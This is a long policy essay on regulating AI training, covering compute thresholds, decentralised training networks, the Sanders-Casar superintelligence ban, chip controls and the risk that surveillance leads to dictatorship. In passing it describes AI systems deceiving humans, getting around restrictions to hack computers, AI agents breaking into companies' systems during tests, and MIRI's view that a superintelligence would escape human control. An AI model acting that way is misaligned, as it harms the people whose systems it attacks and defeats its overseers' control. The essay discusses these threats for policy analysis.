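Under the 2023 US executive order on AI, an owner with ten sites of 50,000 H100s each would have had no cluster to report, although it would have had to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, wherever the run took place. MIRI's proposed treaty would cover clusters starting at 16 H100s.

The training-compute threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in California's SB 53. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

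| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has to comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for biological data | Report the run and its security measures |
| EU AI Act | In force | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate the model's risks and test its safeguards |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days |
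| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | Large frontier developers | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 |

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model. The EU's AI Act goes furthest, because the European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act mostly doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market. A provider that passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can keep training in the meantime.

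Today's decentralised runs fall below the main thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and a two-hundredth of California's 10²⁶. If such runs grow 20-fold a year from the end of 2026, they will pass the European threshold around the end of 2027 and the Californian one in autumn 2028. At 5-fold a year, the dates are late 2028 and spring 2030. The revoked American order would have covered a run of Covenant-72B's size if it had trained a biological model, because the reporting threshold for those was 10²³ FLOP and Covenant-72B used almost five times that.

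Keeping a threshold at the right level is also difficult. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional article by the policy analyst Dean Ball, explains why. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold applies to more and more small companies. If lawmakers raise the threshold to spare these companies, it misses small models that have become as capable as the old large ones. Ball's example is GPT-4, which some 8-billion-parameter models matched on important benchmarks 18 months after its release.

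California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to solve the first half of this problem by covering only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train. The newer laws use revenue for a similar purpose. A revenue test exempts start-ups, but it also exempts a decentralised network, because its organisers may earn almost nothing however large a model they train.

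### Who is the developer of a shared model?

A disclosure law has to specify who must disclose. The EU places its duties on the "provider", roughly the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether free or paid. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, when a consortium develops and releases a model, the provider is usually the coordinator, though in some cases it may be the consortium itself.

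That works well for the large runs so far, since a company coordinated each of them, but badly for a peer-to-peer network with no coordinator. Officials could try to treat the whole network as the provider, but it may have no address, bank account or legal representative, and its members may not know each other's names.

California's wording leaves a different gap. SB 53 applies to a person who trains a frontier model, or starts to train one, and who has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP for it. Suppose that 100 participants contribute equally to a run of exactly that size:

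10²⁶ ÷ 100 = 10²⁴ FLOP each

Each participant has used only a hundredth of the threshold. A court might still decide that the organisers had started the run and intended to use the full amount, but the law would be harder to apply to a participant who merely joined. Its fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and none of the organisations behind the runs described earlier is known to earn close to that.

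Legislators could close this gap without draconian measures. SB 1047 defined a person to include any group of people "acting in concert", and a new law could do the same and require the group's coordinator to report. This would cover the networks that exist now. A better definition would not solve the problem of a leaderless network, because the authorities would still have to find the people in it.

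### Identity checks on cloud customers

Several proposals would require companies that rent out chips to identify their customers, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models with abilities useful for cyberattacks. SB 1047 would have required checks on any customer who bought enough computing power to train a model the bill covered.

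Ball objects in Hyperdimensional that anyone splitting a training run between providers would know from a threshold for these checks exactly how small to make each part. He was unsure in 2024 whether one run could use data centres with different owners. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B have since shown that it can, at least for models of up to 72 billion parameters.

The checks would still give investigators more records to compare. But a threshold low enough to catch each part of a widely scattered training run would also catch students and small firms. Participants could join Covenant-72B by renting a single eight-chip server.

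Ball expected that some version of the Commerce Department's rule would almost certainly become policy. The Biden administration left office without finalising it, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047. No general duty to identify AI customers appears to have replaced them.

A vaguer version of the idea has survived in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley, would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI systems and then draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, the plan must include proposals for continuously monitoring hardware and cloud computing. The full Senate has not debated the bill. It would only require officials to suggest ideas, but it shows that a conservative senator can propose monitoring hardware and remain in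 his party's mainstream.

### Two models withdrawn and a reward for informers

The American government's strongest action against an AI model so far relied on a power it already had. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. In the same period OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

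President Trump had signed an order that month inviting developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order called this voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is a licensing system in practice. The administration has thus come close to requiring licences, despite rejecting them in principle. Because it did so without a vote in Congress, the episode is better evidence of what an administration can do than of what voters would support.

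The withdrawal worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, so it can stop serving them to customers. It would have failed against a network that had already published its model, because users would keep their copies and American export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can download. The department could have acted earlier against a company coordinating the training, but only if it had known about the run.

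Congress has also moved towards paying informers. In 2025 the senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would use fines for breaking the export rules on AI chips to reward the people who reported the violations. The Senate passed the bill in 2026.

This is close to one of the four measures that Rahman recommended against hidden networks, and its progress suggests that such rewards are well inside the Overton window. They cost the public nothing and threaten only people who break an existing law. But the bill concerns smuggling, and someone who legally bought chips and used them for a secret training run in Ohio would break no export rule, so an employee who reported it would earn nothing. Congress would need to ban or restrict the training before such a report could earn a reward.

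### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily stop work on the most advanced ordinary models. Sanders is an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence as either any AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or any AI that could work out how to destroy humanity, or strip it of power, and then do so (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, issued before the full text, suggested a lower bar, including systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would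 say that today's best models already meet that description.

The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe these five:

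- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

One trait is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company.

The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, the same threshold as the EU's. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill sets no deadline for this, so Congress could prolong the pause for years by being slow to fund the department. After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

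Violations of the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The criminal penalties also cover recklessness, according to *Reason*, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a developer meant to break the law. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it.

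Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes a strong objection to the list of traits. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. By their own account, then, the bill would outlaw the models that leading companies have today. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly about medical breakthroughs. That may be the intention, but a ban on any system able to deceive people would be hard to confine to the frontier.

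### Would the bill reach a scattered network?

On paper, the bill covers decentralised training better than any law now in force. The pause depends on the total computing used, wherever the chips are, so splitting a run across small sites would give an evader no legal advantage. The ban on funding could also apply to people who pay for the machines. A run the size of Covenant-72B would fall below the pause's threshold, but the ban on precursor traits seems to apply to runs of any size.

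The ban on possession would affect far more people. Many capable models are free to download, and some of them can deceive people or help with AI research. Read literally, the bill would make it illegal to keep a copy of such a model on a home computer. That would be draconian in the sense used here, because it would threaten people who have never trained a model. Prosecutors would probably ignore most of them, and a court might read the six traits narrowly, but people with copies couldn't count on either to keep them out of prison.

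The bill would do little to help investigators find a hidden network. The provisions its sponsors and reporters describe concern AI systems and the companies that make them. They include no chip registry, location checks or limit on the size of an unregistered cluster. Investigators could charge a network's members with a crime, which they mostly cannot do now, but they would still need informers or a lucky search to identify those members.

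MIRI's treaty controls chips and leaves existing models alone, while the American bill controls the models themselves. A ban on possessing a model file is hard to enforce without searching people's computers, which the bill's sponsors have not proposed.

### Who supports the ban

Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. The bill's supporters include several employees of leading AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

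Some groups that share the sponsors' fears have not backed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that it wanted "a more measured approach". The technology think tank ITIF (2026) opposes the bill outright, calling a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and lower prices.

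President Trump's opposition matters most for now. At the United Nations that same week, he again opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Cappelletti reports that Trump's resistance to more oversight has put him at odds with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) suggests that the bill matters even if it fails, because it shows that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive policy. By the Mackinac Center's theory, politicians rarely get far ahead of their voters, so this is some evidence that the range of policies voters will accept has shifted since 2023, when reporters laughed at a question about extinction. The evidence is weak, however, because Sanders represents a safe seat and has spent decades supporting policies that most of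 his colleagues considered extreme.

Casar has since turned to a narrower proposal, posting "Ban RSI" in early November 2026. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. A day earlier, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Casar said in an interview that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be a really important priority in the next Congress and might even attract Republicans.

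A narrower bill would be easier to pass but hard to write. Reason notes that the original bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. AI systems already write much of the code at the leading companies, so a definition would have to separate ordinary programming help from the feedback loop that worries Casar. Inspectors could then check a handful of companies, but they would have much more trouble with a small team that used a downloaded model to improve its training methods, and that is where a decentralised network would benefit most.

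Some British lawmakers also want a national ban. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes one who told colleagues that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The lawmaker assumes that superintelligence would sit in the kind of site that decentralised training would make unnecessary. The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

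### China's position

Casar says some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to one. The bill therefore directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and Sanders has urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi Jinping. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

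China regulates AI more closely than the United States in some ways, but mostly to control what the public sees. Since August 2023, companies have had to follow national rules on the content and security of generative AI services, and many have had to register their models before launch. The rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They contain no compute threshold and would not stop a training run.

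China supports international cooperation on AI safety and proposed a new world organisation for AI in July 2025, but it has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres or accepted a limit on training. Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 put AI on both governments' agenda, but a ban on superintelligence would require much more from each of them than talks.

### Montana's right to compute

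Opponents of hardware controls have also won legislation. In April 2025, Montana Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Right to Compute Act, the first law of its kind in the United States. It protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. The state may restrict this ability only if doing so is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest.

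This is close to the test American courts apply to limits on fundamental rights, which governments often fail. Suppose Montana wanted to limit private owners to 16 high-end chips. Preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest, but the state would also have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. Rahman's ratings would make that difficult, because he considers whistleblower rewards highly effective against private groups and almost no burden on anyone else. A registry would be easier to defend than a limit, because owners could keep using their chips.

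The Act protects less than its name suggests. It covers computing only for lawful purposes, so the legislature could ban a type of training and then punish people who used their computers for it. The Act lists several government interests as compelling, including action against fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisance from large data centres. It also requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management plan. It binds only the state and its local governments, so if Congress passed a national chip registry, federal law would override Montana's.

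Its main effect is therefore political. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has published its own version, and legislators in New Hampshire proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution. A politician who wanted to restrict home computers would now face an organised movement with a simple slogan. The Chip Security Act met similar caution in Washington, where its sponsors expressly ruled out kill switches to get support for location checks alone.

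### What the polls asked

For several years, polls have found majorities in favour of slowing AI down. In April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults on whether they would support a pause on some kinds of AI development. It estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause and 25% would oppose it.

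In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organised that letter, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. It reported that 64% thought developers should wait until such AI was proven safe and controllable or never build it. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. The 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superhuman AI if it passed good enough tests, so it overstates support for a bill like Sanders and Casar's. The institute also campaigns for such restrictions.

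Gallup found a larger majority for a much milder policy in spring 2025. In its survey of about 3,100 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

All three polls came before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests. Common Dreams presents the bill by Sanders and Casar as a response to such incidents. Support for a pause may well have grown since then, but people who approve of one in a survey may not care enough to change their vote, and the questions mentioned few of the drawbacks.

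Pollsters do not seem to have published any survey on whether Americans would accept controls on their own hardware. A useful survey would include separate questions about registering a powerful graphics card, running only approved programs on it and accepting a slower internet connection, and would explain what each restriction was for. The answers could differ greatly. Few people own 16 H100s, so many might support a limit that would never affect them, but capping internet speeds at 10 megabits a second would affect almost every household surveyed.

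Support for "banning superintelligence" is poor evidence of support for the measures that would enforce a ban against a decentralised network, at least until someone asks people about those measures directly. Someone can sincerely want companies to stop and still refuse to let an inspector look at a home computer. But people might accept very intrusive measures if they were persuaded that their neighbour's machines could help to kill them.

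### The votes on data centres

Voters have been much firmer about large data centres. On 3 November 2026 communities in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry lost almost everywhere, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Opposition to data centres also unites politicians who agree on little else. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both oppose them. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, 2026).

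These votes against data centres are better evidence than a survey because they have real consequences, but they are mostly about the effects on nearby residents. Opponents complained of higher electricity bills, heavy water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Someone who votes against a noisy data centre nearby has not voted to let officials inspect private computers, and might have no objection to the same chips in another state.

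The votes may even make AI harder to regulate. Local bans give operators another reason, besides the shortage of power, to spread training over several sites. A few extra sites would make little difference if each still held tens of thousands of chips. But if opposition pushed companies towards much smaller buildings, inspectors would have more sites to visit, and the sites would be harder to spot by satellite.

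## Whether the cure would be worse than the disease

Some people who take the danger of AI seriously still oppose severe controls on computing because they fear the controls could lead to a permanent dictatorship. Politicians also have reason to hesitate, because the controls would burden the public now to prevent a harm that experts dispute. But waiting for wider support also has a drawback, because chips and training methods keep spreading in the meantime.

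### The risk of a permanent dictatorship

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a LessWrong post by thedavidsj, argues that slowing AI down could do much more harm than a short delay, depending on how governments do it. The post responds to campaigners, who often say that the world can either accept a large risk of extinction or slow AI down and lose only a little time. It argues that whoever controlled the world's supply of computing power would be extremely powerful, because the controls would have to be severe and so much depends on computers. That authority could become a dictatorship that nobody could remove, and life under it might be worse than extinction. In thedavidsj's view, the danger is especially great now, when many democracies are weakening and their leaders might use the controls to stay in power.

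In a post that gives no figures, thedavidsj suggests that draconian controls would probably do more harm than they prevented. Some export controls and customer checks seem justifiable to thedavidsj, who thinks the risk grows with the severity of the measure and reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips.

A simple formula shows what the disagreement depends on. Let p₀ be the chance of extinction without controls and p₁ the chance with them. Let q be the chance that the controls cause a permanent dictatorship that would not otherwise have arisen, and b how bad that would be compared with extinction. Leaving out ordinary costs, the controls are worth having if:

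p₀ − p₁ > q × b

Suppose that the chance of extinction is 10% and that controls would halve it. If a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction, the controls must add less than 5 percentage points to the risk of one to be worthwhile. If it is twice as bad, they must add less than 2.5. Nobody can measure these quantities, but if controls barely reduce the risk of extinction, even a small increase in the risk of dictatorship would make them do more harm than good.

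### Are AI chips like uranium?

Supporters of chip controls often compare them with controls on uranium, which few people consider draconian, but thedavidsj thinks the comparison fails because AI chips, like other computer chips, are general-purpose. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the fuel and the power stations without checking what people do with the electricity. Controlling AI chips closely means watching the people and businesses that use them. After months of searching, thedavidsj found no technical method that would block only the dangerous uses and leave everyone else's privacy intact, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

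The comparison fits large data centres better than the post suggests. Under MIRI's treaty, people could keep using existing AI models over the internet, much as households use electricity from an inspected nuclear plant. Customers who run their own programs on rented chips would have less privacy, because inspectors might rerun some of their work.

The comparison with nuclear inspections works much worse for small sites. Uranium can't be enriched on a home computer, but Pluralis has trained a model largely on consumer GPUs. To stop a network like that by inspection, officials would have to look inside machines that people own for other reasons. Decentralised training strengthens the objection that the cure would be worse than the disease, because it moves the computing that governments want to control from a few industrial buildings into homes and offices.

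In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the comparison for another reason. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, because the main techniques are well known and rival countries can match the best models within months. This seems too strong for training, which still needs scarce chips, but it is true of finished models.

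### Who would hold power without controls?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of the treaty, such as tracking researchers and gathering chips into supervised buildings, but argue that the present course is much more likely to end in dictatorship. A private company, perhaps with government help, will probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If its makers could control it, between one and ten people might hold economic and military power that nobody could challenge. A halt would give the world time to set up institutions to govern such a system.

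This reply is about a superintelligence that obeys its makers, whereas MIRI thinks that one built with present methods would obey nobody and kill everyone. The reply is therefore most persuasive to people who are more optimistic than MIRI about controlling AI. It does little to persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is coming, because in their view a worldwide inspection system would risk tyranny and prevent nothing.

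Scher and colleagues also note that the US government already surveils people extensively, including Americans, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest limiting any new powers to a narrow purpose, sharing control between countries and making the system's work transparent. Sharing control would make it harder for either superpower to turn the inspections against the other, but it would protect people less well from their own governments, because domestic police and intelligence agencies would do much of the searching for chips. An American veto on the treaty's council, for example, would not stop the Chinese police from using a chip registry against a dissident.

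The powers might also be hard to keep narrow. The treaty's thresholds can change after it takes effect, and they would have to fall as training became more efficient. Each reduction would bring more people under supervision, even if no one intended to create a police state.

### When might near-total surveillance be justified?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to answer this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

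Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A ban on nuclear physics would then have failed, because other scientists would have rediscovered the method or leaked it. In what he calls the optimistic version, governments might have confiscated all glass, paid informers and raided homes after a few cities had been destroyed.

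Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or something equally bad. The conditions are that states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its worst problems of cooperation, and people have very varied motives. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

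If anyone could destroy a city with household materials, the police would have to catch every attacker in advance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software screens the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At $140 per person, covering 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year.

Bostrom does not recommend building it. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be sure it is false. He does not say whether more surveillance would be good overall, only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason in favour of it.

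Decentralised training is not yet a case of this kind. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP still needs tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware, more than almost any individual could afford. Bostrom thinks restricting materials works well against some threats but is useless when the materials are already everywhere. AI chips are still scarce enough to restrict. If ordinary PCs could train a model that helped one person kill millions, restricting chips would no longer work, and Bostrom's case for watching everyone would be much harder to dismiss.

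Even then, his argument would not apply well to AI. It supports the power to stop acts that a very large majority of people strongly condemn, such as blowing up a city, but many people want more capable AI and would see no harm in helping to build it. A state that watched everyone to prevent AI training would be suppressing something that a large minority approved of, which is closer to political repression than to policing.

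In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also objects that it is hard to predict which technologies will do harm, that a dangerous one may also protect people from other dangers, and that those who steer technology have motives besides making the world better. A commenter on that essay accepted these points but thought that people can still judge many technologies well enough to act.

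The point about motives is the most serious one for surveillance. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots crush rebellions and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. He thinks such a system may be technically possible but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

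### Decentralised AI as a check on power

Decentralised training might be part of the solution if the main fear is concentrated power. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could help people and countries avoid losing economic and political power to a few AI providers. Networks could also learn from private data, such as records from cars, without the owners handing it over. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall, but they think governments may not need to intervene if networks lag far behind the frontier and defences improve.

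Long argues, for example, that if most schoolchildren learned from AI tutors built on models owned by a handful of companies, those companies would influence how a generation answered questions such as whether oligopolies are bad. Small countries have a similar problem, since they cannot afford to train frontier models and must use foreign ones, under rules their citizens never voted for. In a decentralised training network, they could contribute chips in return for a share of the model and a say in its design. Long also expects less pressure to cut corners on safety, because developers would gain more by pooling their computers than by racing each other.

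But Long's network would give contributors ownership in proportion to the computing power they supply, and five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Long accepts that large clusters could join and that bigger contributors would have more influence. Unless the rules prevented it, a cloud company could end up owning most of a model meant to be shared.

Safety and usefulness also conflict. A network years behind the frontier is not very dangerous, but it can do little to restrain the companies ahead of it. It could restrain them if it caught up, but it would then be more dangerous, because nobody could switch it off. The more modest benefits are easier to get, because a school or a small country can use a shared model that is behind the frontier but good enough for its needs.

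### Making society harder to harm

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They want governments to put much more effort into it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that works no matter who has the models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case, noting that many existing approaches to AI risk concentrate on how companies develop and release AI.

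Cybersecurity is the best example. Programs called fuzzers, which anyone can download, bombard software with unusual inputs and have long found flaws at a scale no human could match. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that defenders still gained an advantage because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. The transition was not painless, and teenagers once brought down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan would now fund AI-assisted testing of hospitals, schools and power grids, many of which are poorly defended.

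In biology, someone with instructions from an AI model still has to obtain materials, find equipment and learn laboratory skills. Governments can make each step harder, for instance by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and by tracking dangerous materials. These defences suit leaderless networks particularly well, because a DNA company can refuse a suspicious order without knowing who trained the model that the customer used.

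Scher and colleagues call such work a noble aim but think it is insufficient. They expect some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, to be cheap and extremely hard to defend against. Even if defenders eventually secured all important software, AI systems might attack it first. A superintelligence might also invent weapons or methods of manipulation that nobody had prepared for.

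The two sides are partly discussing different dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is mainly about people misusing AI, while MIRI is mainly worried about AI that escapes human control. Screening DNA orders could stop a novice with a chatbot, but it would be a weak defence against an AI much smarter than the people doing the screening.

The slowness of decentralised networks could give defenders time to prepare for misuse. At growth rates of 5- to 20-fold a year, the networks would match Grok 4's training run roughly four to five and a half years after xAI released the model. However, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and those that anyone can download at a few months at most. While companies keep releasing downloadable models, these are a much faster route to dangerous abilities than decentralised training, and defenders have only those few months to prepare.

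Governments have done little to build resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way American government works. Resilience requires many agencies, lawmakers and businesses to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. Restrictions are also morally satisfying, because they fall mainly on the companies that create the risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan judge how "extraordinary" an intervention is by how far it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people who did not cause them and bypasses normal lawmaking. MIRI's chip limit clearly does the first two, but adopting it through a ratified treaty would avoid the third. Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for more power to grow as AI improves, so they ask supporters of such measures to specify where they would stop. MIRI partly does this by setting numerical limits, but it intends those limits to change.

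### Certain costs and invisible success

A politician who accepted MIRI's argument would still have strong reasons not to act on it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains them in *Import AI 410* (2025). He imagines a senior official who is already worried about a war in Europe, rising prices and seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. A young expert then announces that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless the official deals with it now. Other experts say the technology is mostly hype, or that it matters enormously and the government should leave it alone.

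Every possible response has immediate drawbacks. Export controls hurt a huge industry and increase tension with other countries. A new AI institute needs staff and money that other groups also want. Officials who negotiate voluntary commitments have to bargain with companies that have more people and better information, and critics will then say the companies have captured the government. Passing a law means calling in many political favours, and opponents will spend years looking for its faults.

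If all this works, the official will have delayed or prevented a disaster that most people knew nothing about. Of those who did know, only a minority thought it would happen. Clark expects that when the official asks the young expert how it went, the expert will say that these were the minimum steps and that the danger has meanwhile grown.

Clark was writing about fairly mild policies, most of which affect companies. A cap on home internet speeds would burden voters directly. Its success would also be harder to see, because nobody would know which training networks it had prevented. This helps to explain why lawmakers have preferred disclosure rules for a few large developers. But they would face the same incentives whether the danger was real or imaginary, so their preference does not show that they are right.

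### What could change their minds

Warnings from people inside the industry have made the danger harder to ridicule. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes several from that September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. Days later, Dario Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing the development of the best models.

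X and Sharma (2026) write in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk also back calls to slow down. X and Sharma accept that the motives may be selfish but think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. That concern can count against controls as well as for them, because governments are among the most likely oppressors.

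Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose starting with transparency and confidence-building between countries, then adding stricter limits as political support grows. Arms control has usually developed this way. Governments could begin with policies that are already politically acceptable and find out whether inspections work before relying on them. The plan's weakness is that its final limits are public. An opponent of a simple chip registry can point to the 16-chip limit and say that the registry is the first step towards it. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act had to rule out a kill switch even though they had never proposed one.

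A visible disaster would change opinion much faster. Bostrom thinks that if terrorists had destroyed several great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Smaller accidents can help too, since they give engineers real failures to study, as plane crashes do for air-safety investigators. The AI break-ins of summer 2026 were one such accident, and they added to the pressure for a ban on superintelligence, but lawmakers did not respond with controls on private hardware.

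Waiting for a disaster is risky even for people who want strict controls. If a harmful model had already spread through a network, limits on training would come too late, and governments would have to control how people used their computers. A frightened legislature would also be more likely to pass the sort of law that thedavidsj fears. Bostrom makes a related argument for acting early, which is that a surveillance system planned in calm conditions, with safeguards, might prevent a government from building a more brutal one in a crisis. This argument is good only if the crisis is likely, because the planned system would itself create a risk of tyranny.

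Habryka hopes for a moral stigma against building superintelligence, which would rely less on the police but would probably take longer. The campaign against drunk driving took decades, even though drunk drivers had visible victims.

### The cost of waiting

Campaigners against superintelligence may not have decades. Scher and colleagues warn that delay lets AI chips spread, which makes them harder to find and monitor. Governments that come to see superintelligence as a strategic prize may also start building secret data centres, which MIRI thinks probably do not exist yet on a large scale. Since nobody can predict when training will produce a dangerous ability, a government that waits for proof may act too late.

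Decentralised networks add to the pressure. If they grow fivefold a year while training methods improve threefold, their effective growth is fifteenfold. Closing the thousandfold gap between Covenant-72B's run and Grok 4's would then take:

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 2.6 years

A network that lost nothing to inefficiency could therefore train a model as capable as Grok 4 by mid-2029, counting from the end of 2026.

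Governments rarely reach international agreements that quickly. Bostrom points to the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear weapons might destroy them and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by giving up most of their arsenals. After decades of talks, they had agreed only to limited reductions. He notes that by the time one reluctant government is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. A danger may become obvious only shortly before the last chance to prevent it, or even afterwards if people can deny it until then.

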